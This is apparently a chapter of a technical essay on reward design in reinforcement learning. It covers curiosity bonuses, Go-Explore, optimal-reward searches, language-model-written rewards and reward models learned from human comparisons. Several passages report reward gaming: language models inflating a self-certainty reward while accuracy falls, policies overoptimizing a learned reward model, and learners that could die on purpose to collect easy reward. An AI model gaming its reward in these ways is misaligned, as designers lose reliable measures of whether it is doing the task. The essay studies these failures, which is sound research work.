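A learner rewarded for prediction error will keep watching a television that shows random static, because it can never learn to predict the static. If it is rewarded for reducing its error instead, it will work on a puzzle until it has solved it and then move on to something else.

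Progress is much harder to measure than error. The learner has to estimate its error on the same kind of event twice, and a single observation usually changes a large network's error by less than the error's normal variation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure progress. Bellemare and colleagues proved that one measure of it, the information an observation gives the learner about its surroundings, is at most 1/N̂ under certain conditions on the model, where N̂ is the pseudo-count. 1/N̂ is therefore an easily computed substitute for progress, but it is only an upper limit, because the learner may have nothing to learn from a new state.

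*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new bonus based on learning progress and describes the television problem as still open. It was inspired by a 2021 study by Ten and colleagues, which found that people naturally monitor their own learning progress as they explore. This suggests that brains can estimate progress well enough to use it, but doesn't show that they reward it, since people could also monitor progress to decide what will be useful later.

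### Remembering the way back

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2020) argues that forgetting is the main obstacle to exploration. Suppose a learner explores half of a building's left wing, then finds the right wing and spends a long time there. It may forget how to reach the unexplored half of the left wing, and it has already used up the curiosity bonuses that led there. The paper calls this detachment.

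A second problem is called derailment. Most learners explore by adding random actions throughout an episode, and these actions can throw them off course before they reach a distant room. If the room takes 100 correct actions to reach and 5% of actions are random, the learner gets there without a random action only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

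1. Choose a place from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Save any new places, along with any better routes to old ones.

Afterwards, a learner trains on the best routes until it can follow them despite random disturbances in the game. Go-Explore identifies new places by shrinking each screen until similar screens look the same, then grouping those screens into one cell. In another version, the researchers defined the cells by hand, using the room, the player's position, the level and the keys.

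| Montezuma's Revenge | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO, a standard learner, without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Best earlier program | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 |
| Human world record | 1.2 million |
| Go-Explore with hand-chosen cells | 1,731,645 |

In a further experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. A learner with a bonus for visiting new cells also found none, although it used the same cells as Go-Explore and had 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore had in its exploration phase. Go-Explore found successful routes to all four shelves, and the policies trained on them worked 99% of the time. Go-Explore and the bonus learner defined novelty in the same way, so the difference in results came from how they used it.

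Restoring a saved state is impossible outside a simulator. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learns a policy for returning to earlier states, but the results in the table relied on saved states. The designers' knowledge entered through something other than the reward, as it did with TD-Gammon's hand-made features. This is still true of recent work such as *TopoExplore* (2026), which also uses cells based on the level, room, keys and position in its tests on Montezuma's Revenge.

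### Beyond one game

Researchers had tuned many of these bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so it was hard to know how well they worked on other games. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) tested four bonuses on 60 Atari games, adding each in turn to the same learner, Rainbow. It compared them with a learner that usually took the action it rated best and occasionally took a random one.

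On Montezuma's Revenge, agents given a curiosity bonus, either RND or one of two kinds of pseudo-count, averaged close to 5,000 points, far more than the comparison agent. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses didn't visibly help, and on one of them, Gravitar, exploring with random actions worked clearly better. Over all 60 games, the bonuses improved some scores and lowered others by about as much. Tuning the bonuses on other games didn't change this conclusion, and neither did training five times as long on the hard games.

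RND's original results were somewhat better. RND raised the average score from 0 to 1,859 on Venture and from 105 to 8,666 on Private Eye, but did little or nothing on three other hard games. Part of the difference may come from techniques other than the bonus. In an earlier version of their study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), Ali Taïga's group noted that they had tested only the bonus, without other techniques critical to RND's performance.

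Whether a curiosity bonus helps also depends on the learner. Researchers had classified the six games as hard because an older program failed at them with random exploration, but Ali Taïga and colleagues found that stronger learners did not fail in this way. A bonus helps when finding the reward is the main difficulty. Otherwise it distracts the learner by changing what it is trying to maximize.

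### Learning without a task

In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained learners on prediction error alone, without any reward from the task, in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They used the game score only to measure the results. They also hid the end of each episode from the learner, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, a reward of +1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

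The best version of the curiosity-driven learner scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks harder to predict. Losing brings back the original wall, which the learner has already seen many times. Curiosity therefore rewards the learner for hitting bricks and staying alive, and the learner scores points as a side effect.

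Burda and colleagues suggested that rewarding curiosity works because game designers arrange new sights and challenges to lead players towards the goal. Where they don't, a curious learner can do worse than random play, as happened in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. When two curious learners played Pong against each other, their rallies eventually became so long that the game malfunctioned. Keeping the rallies going took skill, but a player trained to win would have tried to end them.

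Curiosity can also run out before the learner gets far. Pathak and colleagues' learner got through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game, learning to dodge and kill enemies along the way. It then reached a pit that took a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Like the lock with twenty switches, the pit gave no reward for a partly correct sequence, and the learner had no sign that anything lay beyond it. With much longer training and larger batches, the learner in the later study reached 11 levels, so the pit was not a permanent limit.

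Other intrinsic rewards aim at control instead of surprise. Empowerment measures how much the learner's actions can affect what happens to it:

E(s) = max I(A; S′), over all ways of choosing the action A

I(A; S′) is the number of bits of information that the action A provides about the next state S′. If four actions reliably lead to four different places, empowerment is 2 bits. If the learner is stuck in a hole and every action has the same result, empowerment is 0. A noisy television adds nothing to empowerment if the learner can't influence what it shows.

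Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, rewarded learners for having skills that are easy to tell apart. The learner receives a random skill number z at the start of an episode, and a second network, q, tries to guess the number from the states the learner visits. The reward is:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here p(z) is the chance of guessing the skill correctly without seeing the state. With four skills, the agent earns log 4 in a state that identifies the skill with certainty, and 0 in a state that gives no information about it. Simulated robots trained this way learned to walk and jump, and on several standard tasks one of the skills happened to solve the task. But the reward doesn't indicate which skill that is, so someone still has to test the skills on the task.

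A learner without a task can acquire something useful if the new or controllable parts of its surroundings are also the useful ones. Games often meet this condition, and losing does little harm because it only returns the learner to a familiar screen. A real robot, however, could earn a bonus for falling downstairs if it had trouble predicting falls.

Rewarding curiosity may also help a learner with later tasks. Pathak and colleagues trained a learner on curiosity alone in one Doom maze, then moved it to another and rewarded it for finding the vest. It learned faster and reached a higher score than a curious learner that started from scratch. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, a study of human adults, suggests that intrinsic motivations might have evolved for a similar reason, because the knowledge and skills they produce can later help a person survive and reproduce.

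### Curiosity and confidence in language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty or curiosity among the ways to help language models explore, but older rewards of this kind don't transfer to them easily. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) points out that count-based rewards are unsuited to such a large range of choices, while prediction error and random network distillation (RND) need extra networks that are awkward to train at this scale.

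One alternative is to use the probabilities that the model already computes. In *CDE* (2025), the bonus for an answer of T tokens is higher if the model found its own words unlikely:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(oₜ), summed over the answer's tokens

Nonsense is also unlikely, so the method caps the bonus at |r|/κ, where r is the ordinary reward and κ is a number the designer sets. If κ is 4, a correct answer worth 1 can earn at most 0.25 extra. If wrong answers are worth 0, they can earn no bonus, so the bonus encourages variety among correct answers but can't help a model that has never found one.

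*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a capped term for entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. The paper reports substantial gains even when the model has many attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues found that models given ordinary training did worse than the base model in that setting.

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), does nearly the opposite of rewarding curiosity. It rewards a model only for self-certainty, measured by how far its next-token probabilities are from treating every token as equally likely, so no one has to supply correct answers. The paper reports that Intuitor did as well in mathematics as training with checked answers, and sometimes generalized better to other tasks, such as writing code.

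Training that strengthens whatever a model already favours can work if the model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly 60% of the time, and another only 30% of the time because it prefers a particular wrong answer. The training could raise the first figure to 100% and lower the second to 0%, because the reward contains no outside information to distinguish the two cases.

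*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) found that Intuitor's self-certainty can keep rising while its reasoning gets less accurate. In one example, average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the best point in training to 101.60 at the end, but the model still got the answer wrong after checking it repeatedly. The average can also be high when the model is unsure about a few tokens, one of which may decide the answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* claimed that computing self-certainty with the current model guards against exploitation of the reward. These results suggest that the protection is incomplete.

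### What the designer still has to choose

Curiosity can ease the discovery limit, as results from the Doom maze and Montezuma's Revenge show. But people also write the formula for a curiosity reward, and *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes intrinsic motivation as an example of an engineered reward. The formula is less specific than a reward for picking up keys, so a designer can reuse it in many games. The designer still has to decide what counts as new, which features matter and how large the bonus should be.

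Small design choices can have large effects. In RND, raising the discount factor for the game's own reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but also raising the bonus's discount factor lowered it. Burda and colleagues let the bonus carry over from one game to the next, so risking death to reach a new room could be worthwhile. They couldn't do the same with the game's reward, because the learner could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

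Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential-based bonuses don't change which policy is best, but none of these bonuses has that form, so adding one can. A count bonus shrinks with every visit to a state, so the task's reward eventually dominates. A prediction-error bonus may never shrink if the learner finds something it can't predict. An automatic search could choose the bonus formula instead of a person, but someone would still have to decide how to score the results.

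## Can a search find better rewards than people write?

Most people who write reward functions guess a formula, train a learner with it, watch what the learner does and then change the formula. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had written their latest reward by trial and error. A computer can repeat the same loop thousands of times, so it might find rewards that people would miss.

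### Thirty experts and four numbers

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to write a reward for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The learner is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The designer's goal was for the learner to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger.

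Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could have used the objective itself as the reward, with 1 for a step without hunger and 0 otherwise, because every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of them added something to it. In the hardest layout, where food and water are in opposite corners, 53% ended up with a reward that was wrong, in that a learner that maximized it would not have done as well as possible on the objective.

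One participant submitted these numbers:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks sensible. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the learner is lucky enough to get there before it becomes thirsty. It earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. The total is 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas staying at the water earns nearly 0.3.

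Most participants (83%) chose rewards by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learner maximizes the total.

Booth and colleagues also found that some rewards suited only the algorithm and settings their designer had used, which they call overfitting. They retested the participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 participants they could assess, a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one of the algorithms. In one case, an agent trained with a standard algorithm spent about 138,000 training steps without hunger under the discarded reward and about 1,000 under the submitted one. This test is somewhat harsh because it ignored the algorithm each participant had chosen, and the submitted reward may have been better for that algorithm.

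A larger computer experiment avoids this problem. Booth and colleagues trained a simple learner with each of 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the results. They then changed the learner's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. This was only one small game, but the best reward for it depended on the learner.

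### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had already made the learner part of the question. They defined the optimal reward function as the one whose trained learner scores best on the designer's objective:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all reward functions r in a set R

Here h is the full training history of a particular learner, trained on r in an environment drawn at random from some collection. F(h) is the score the designer's objective gives that history, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The learner tries to maximize r and does not receive F, while an outer loop searches for the r that leads to the highest F.

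The objective can itself serve as a reward, so R normally includes it. The optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the objective, and the question is whether it does better.

Singh and colleagues invented the hunger and thirst game to test this. They tried 3,240 rewards, giving each learner a lifetime of 75,000 steps. They scored learners only on the number of steps spent without hunger, yet every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalized thirst. The best thirst penalty was only 0.04 per step. With a much larger penalty, the learner drank so often that it had too little time to eat.

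In another of their games, the learner had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. The best reward gave a slightly smaller penalty for a step spent hungry if a box was half open. Learners with this reward practised on the empty boxes, so they could already open them when the food arrived.

### A bird that couldn't see worms

The clearest example comes from a 2010 follow-up article, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, in which Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated a bird in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. Once the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The objective is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

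The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it perfectly, but in that model the chance of food on a square depends only on what the bird can currently observe, not on where it has just looked.

The search considered rewards of this form:

r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

The number c is how many steps ago the bird last took the same action from the same square. An action it took one step ago earns nothing from the second term, while one it took 20 steps ago earns 0.95β₂. The search chose β₁ and β₂, with these results:

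| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (neglected actions) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With the objective as its reward, the bird ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird that moved at random. Its model kept predicting food where it had found some before, so the bird got stuck. Under the best reward, an action the bird had not taken for 20 steps earned about 0.94, over six times the 0.147 it got for eating. The bird therefore kept moving through all three corridors, and it still ate whenever it found a worm.

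Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged could not have produced this result, because the stuck bird was already following the best policy according to its own faulty model.

### Why the learner's limits matter

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argued that a reward different from the objective helps by compensating for something the learner can't do. Their first experiment let the bird see the worm but limited how many steps ahead it could plan.

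A bird that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward, so searching for a better reward didn't help. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward did better than the objective. Between those depths, the best reward helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited learner never needs a reward other than the objective. This nearly follows from their definitions. They let an unlimited learner be any rule for choosing actions based on the full history, including the best possible rule, which no reward can improve on.

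They next made the bird unable to see worms again and compared it with a learner that could remember which corridors it had checked. Over longer runs, the learner with memory ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, and the bird without memory ate about 75 with the best reward. The reward found by the search made up for much of the missing memory, but not all of it.

In two further environments, the learner's model was wrong about a particular place. One had a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew it away from the worm. In each case, the best reward penalized places where the model predicted badly, so the bird took a longer route to avoid them. The reward found for the dark room also worked almost as well in the fan environment as the one found for the fan. A reward can therefore be suited to a learner's weakness, not just to one map.

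The fifth experiment used a standard test in which a learner tries to swing a two-jointed arm up to a target height quickly. For all but the crudest learner, rewarding the height of the arm's tip worked better than rewarding speed, and the search found nearly the same formula each time.

These results qualify Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. The advice is right for a learner with enough time, memory and planning ability. When a learner lacks one of these, the best reward may also depend on how the learner achieves the goal.

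### Evolving rewards and calculating them

Exhaustive search works for four numbers but soon becomes impossible as more are added. With nine possible values for each number, four numbers give 6,561 combinations and ten give about 3.5 billion. Researchers have therefore tried to find good rewards without checking every combination.

The earliest well-known attempt, by David Ackley and Michael Littman in 1991, used simulated evolution. Its creatures looked for food and avoided predators. Each inherited one neural network that rated its situation and another that chose its actions. The rating network stayed fixed for life, and changes in its ratings were the reward that trained the action network. Creatures reproduced when they collected enough energy and died when they ran out, so selection happened without anyone writing a numerical objective. Populations that could both learn and evolve generally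 lasted longer than those that could only evolve.

Singh and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that these inherited ratings are closer to a value function than to primary reward. The experiment still showed that selection could produce a useful training signal from survival and death alone.

In 2010, Dabney and Barto used calculus instead of blind search to find better rewards. Their method records one lifetime, then works backwards through it to calculate how a small change in each reward number would have changed the objective. It adjusts all the numbers at once and starts a new lifetime. On the hunger and thirst game, the method started with random negative rewards and came close to the best reward from the exhaustive search. This took more than 100 lifetimes but only minutes of computing.

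The method had trouble when a learner never ate, because a lifetime score of 0 gave it nothing to calculate from. In those cases, Dabney and Barto made a random change to the reward, mostly lowering it for whatever the learner had done most often. A search for rewards can therefore have the same trouble discovering a first success as the learner inside it.

### Learning the reward during training

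A search that needs a new lifetime for every adjustment is still too slow for a large game. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, adjusted the reward and the policy in the same training run. A neural network produces an extra reward for each action, and the learner trains on the sum of that and the game's own reward. After each update of the policy, the method adjusts the reward network to increase the game's reward alone. It uses the chain rule:

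effect of the reward network on the score = effect of the policy on the score × effect of the reward network on the policy

Suppose that slightly increasing the extra reward for moving left would make the next update raise the probability of moving left by 0.002, and that each additional 0.001 adds 3 points to the game score. Increasing the reward would then add 6 points, so the method increases it.

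Learners with the extra reward did better than ordinary ones on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine. Tuning may explain part of the improvement, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the new method and reported the best, while the ordinary learner kept its default settings.

In a test on five simulated robots, the researchers did no such tuning for each task. They made the test harder by delivering the task's reward only every 20 steps. Adding the learned reward clearly helped four of the robots and hurt the fifth, a four-legged one. In three of the five tasks, a policy trained only on the learned reward did about as well as one trained on both rewards, so the network had captured much of what those tasks required.

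This method accounts for a reward's effect on only the next policy update. It can't learn to reward an action whose benefit comes a thousand updates later, such as exploring now to learn something useful for the rest of training.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) aimed for this kind of long-term benefit. Their reward network receives the learner's whole history across many episodes, and the outer loop tries to maximize the total task reward over the learner's lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a randomly initialized policy, so only the reward function carries over.

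In one of their grid worlds, the learner can collect three objects. Object A is worth anything from −1 to 1, B from −0.5 to 0, and C from 0 to 0.5, with new values in each lifetime. The learned reward encourages the learner to collect A and C in the first two episodes, and then whichever turned out to be worth more. It discourages collecting B throughout, because B's value is never positive.

In another task, the goal is invisible and stays in one place for the learner's lifetime. The learned reward encourages the learner to visit new places until it finds the goal, then stops encouraging exploration. The search found this reward without being programmed to reward curiosity. Hand-written curiosity bonuses kept distracting the learner after it had found the goal.

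When two objects swapped values every 250 episodes, the learned reward began penalizing the agent's current favourite a few episodes before the swap. This made the policy less fixed and quicker to adapt.

The same study compared learned rewards with RL², a method that transfers a trained policy instead of a reward. RL² did better when the learner stayed the same, since it didn't have to start from random behaviour. When the researchers swapped the left and right moves, and the up and down moves, the transferred policy did badly, but the learned reward still trained new learners well. The reward also worked for learners with extra diagonal moves and for learners that used a different algorithm.

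This contrasts with Booth and colleagues' finding that a good reward for one learner can be a bad one for another. The learned reward depends on what happens in the world, not on which action caused it, which explains why it still worked after the controls changed. Its success with a second algorithm is harder to generalize from, because the only reported switch of algorithms was in simple grid worlds.

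### Capture the flag

DeepMind used an outer loop on a much larger scale to train agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting area. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described the work in *Science* in 2019.

The objective was to win, but a win or loss after five minutes of play gives an untrained agent little to learn from. Each of 30 agents therefore had its own internal reward, with a separate weight for each of about a dozen events, such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent. The agents trained on these rewards while playing with and against one another.

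From time to time, a weak agent copied a stronger agent's neural network and reward weights, and the system made small random changes to the reward weights. Agents whose rewards helped them win were copied more often. Since an agent kept its skills when its reward changed, the outer loop never had to restart training.

In a tournament with 40 human players, the trained agents won more often than the humans did. Agents trained only on the final result did much worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the same process also tuned other settings, such as learning rates. People had also chosen which events could earn a reward, such as picking up a flag, and the search adjusted how much each one counted.

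### Rewards written by language models

A language model can suggest which events matter as well as how much they should count. Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues introduced in 2023, gave GPT-4 the source code of a robot simulator and a description of the task in words. The system then repeated these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as short programs.
2. A separate learner trains on each of them.
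3. The system scores each learner on the designer's objective and picks the best reward.
4. GPT-4 receives that reward, with figures on how each part of it changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The system tried 80 rewards over five rounds. Its rewards did better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 robot tasks. With a curriculum, it also trained a simulated hand to spin a pen.

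The comparison somewhat favours Eureka because it could score its attempts on the same objective that decided the final result. GPT-4's training data may also have included similar robot code, so the rewards probably drew on a good deal of human knowledge. That makes "automatic" slightly misleading, though the source of the ideas hardly matters to an engineer who needs a working reward.

A follow-up in 2024, DrEureka, also had the language model choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, such as friction, so that the policy would work on a real robot. A four-legged robot trained this way could balance and walk on a yoga ball.

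### Searching for the learning rule

An outer loop can also keep the reward fixed and change how the agent learns from it. Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025) and called the result DiscoRL.

In DiscoRL, a neural network replaces the hand-written learning rule, such as TD learning, that an ordinary learner uses. The network receives the learner's recent actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the policy and predictions to move towards. The designers did not specify what most of the predictions should mean. An outer loop trained many learners at once and adjusted the network so that they earned higher returns.

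A search on 57 Atari games found a rule that did better on those games than the best rules people had written. The rule also worked well on games not used in the search. A version developed on a wider range of environments did even better on new ones.

DiscoRL used the games' own scores as the reward throughout, so it shows that learners could have been getting more from those scores. It is not evidence that the scores were poor rewards.

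### What does an outer loop cost?

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, describes many systems as having two levels. The outer level is slow and wasteful but uses the true objective, such as survival or avoiding bankruptcy. The inner level learns quickly from a substitute that may be wrong. For example, a company makes millions of decisions, and bankruptcy would teach its staff very little about which ones were good, so they follow sales figures and budgets instead. If those mislead them badly enough, the company fails and others take its place.

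Both levels are useful because an objective whose feedback is too rare or too slow to train a learner can still be used to select a reward that does train it. But if each test of a reward takes a full training run, the outer level yields very little information for the computation it uses.

Byrnes objects that if one training run of an advanced AI is very expensive, nobody can afford to repeat it often enough for an outer loop to tune more than a few parameters. A rough calculation supports him. If each comparison shows only which of two rewards trained the better learner, it gives the outer loop at most one bit. Setting a million parameters, even with one bit each, would therefore take at least a million comparisons.

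The experiments had these costs:

| Search | What it set | Training it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, 2009 | 4 numbers | 3,240 rewards, each tested over full lifetimes |
| Dabney and Barto, hunger and thirst | A simple reward function | More than 100 lifetimes |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2018 | A network with about 1.7 million weights | One run per game, repeated to tune two settings |
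| Capture the flag | About a dozen weights, plus learning settings | 30 learners at once |
| Eureka | A short program | 80 training runs per search |
| DiscoRL | A neural network | Roughly three ordinary runs' worth of play on each of 57 games |

The reward network has 1.7 million weights, calculated from its published design. That is far more than a few parameters, and the search set them in the same run that trained the policy. Byrnes's objection therefore holds only for outer loops that update after a run ends, using nothing but its score. A gradient-based search avoids the problem by using the same experience to estimate which way to move every weight.

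Searching with calculus also takes a lot of computation. The 2020 version of Zheng's method would have had to work backwards through thousands of policy updates to find the true effect of a reward on a whole lifetime, which Zheng and colleagues considered infeasible. They instead went back a limited number of updates and used a learned critic to estimate the rest of the lifetime. The objection therefore still applies in a weaker form, because the search depends more on estimates when a reward takes effect more slowly.

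Eureka instead avoids a large search by using a language model, which starts with good guesses. Its 80 attempts would be far too few to find a working program at random. Even 80 training runs are practical only because simulated robots train quickly. A company that can afford to train its largest model only once can't use the same procedure on it.

Such a company could search with small models and apply the result to a large one. The main uncertainty is whether this would work. Zheng's learned rewards and DiscoRL's rule both transferred to learners or games outside the original search. But Booth and colleagues found that changing one setting almost completely reshuffled the ranking of rewards. Sorg's results are another reason for caution, because a reward that compensates for a small model's weakness may be useless or harmful to a large model that doesn't have that weakness.

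Even a search that finds a better reward may not be worth the computing time it uses. *Strong Mitigation*, by Bratman, Singh and colleagues, uses the term "weak mitigation" for cases where a better reward merely exists for a limited learner. A stricter test is whether the search helps the learner more than spending the same computing time on ordinary training would. The search passes this test for the bird with no memory, because more training on the objective would have left the bird stuck. In the Atari games, an ordinary learner keeps improving with practice, so a fair comparison would have to include all the runs used for tuning.

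A search also depends on the environments people choose for it. In CoinRun, a search that tested learners only on levels with the coin at the far right would not favor a reward that taught them to seek the coin over one that taught them to run right.

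## Can a reward be learned from human judgement?

Many people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few could write a formula that does so. An outer loop doesn't remove this difficulty, because it also needs a way to score the finished learner. Engineers can instead train a network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, then use its predictions as the reward.

### From comparisons to a reward

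Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips, a skill for which they saw no clear way to write a reward. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The learner practises, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more from the current reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the learner, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
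3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them.

The reward model gives each step of a clip a number, and these add up to a total, R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model turns the totals into a predicted choice:

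P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Totals of 102 and 101 give the same figure, since only the difference matters, as with Elo ratings. Fitting the model minimizes the negative log of the probability it gave to the person's choice. That loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second, so a surprising choice changes the model more. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that a few careless answers wouldn't distort the fit.

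Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and repeat after the researchers made 900 comparisons of its behaviour, which took less than an hour. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) later used a hand-coded backflip reward, so it was evidently possible to write one, but the comparisons saved people from having to work it out.

On eight standard robot tasks, learners trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as learners trained on the tasks' own rewards. Atari games were harder. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

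People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. For the rest, the learner depended on how well the reward model generalized.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A policy trained on a reward model tends to find behaviour that the model scores too highly. At first, raising the score still improves the results the designer wants, but past some point it makes them worse, which is called overoptimization.

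Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model. They trained smaller reward models to predict those labels, optimized policies against the small models, and used the gold model to check the results.

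The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the policy, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

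Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how quickly the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later. The researchers chose the first curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance moved (d) | Gold score (R) |
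|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers. The small model's score keeps rising because adding more answers to choose from can't lower the highest score.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the system picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a description of a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado at −0.34 and the sponge at 0.48. Results on individual questions are noisy, though, and the answer picked from 30,000 had a good gold score again.

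Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance. Half of every gain in the reward model's score is then a gain in the gold score, so the gold score rises more slowly than expected but never falls. A fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the answers in the training comparisons. For example, if longer answers were always better in those comparisons, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues reported seeing this problem in other experiments at OpenAI.

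Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold scores. A larger policy gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance. Some newer methods train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results.

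Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in gold score is at most:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is how much the gold score varies between answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. When p is 0.1, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about half. Aouad and colleagues concluded that K should grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

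In their experiments, which used 600 to 300,000 comparisons, this slow growth fit the results well, although a plain logarithm fit almost as well in several of them. A model with 70 billion weights supplied the labels instead of people, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers without training a policy.

### Rubrics and AI judges

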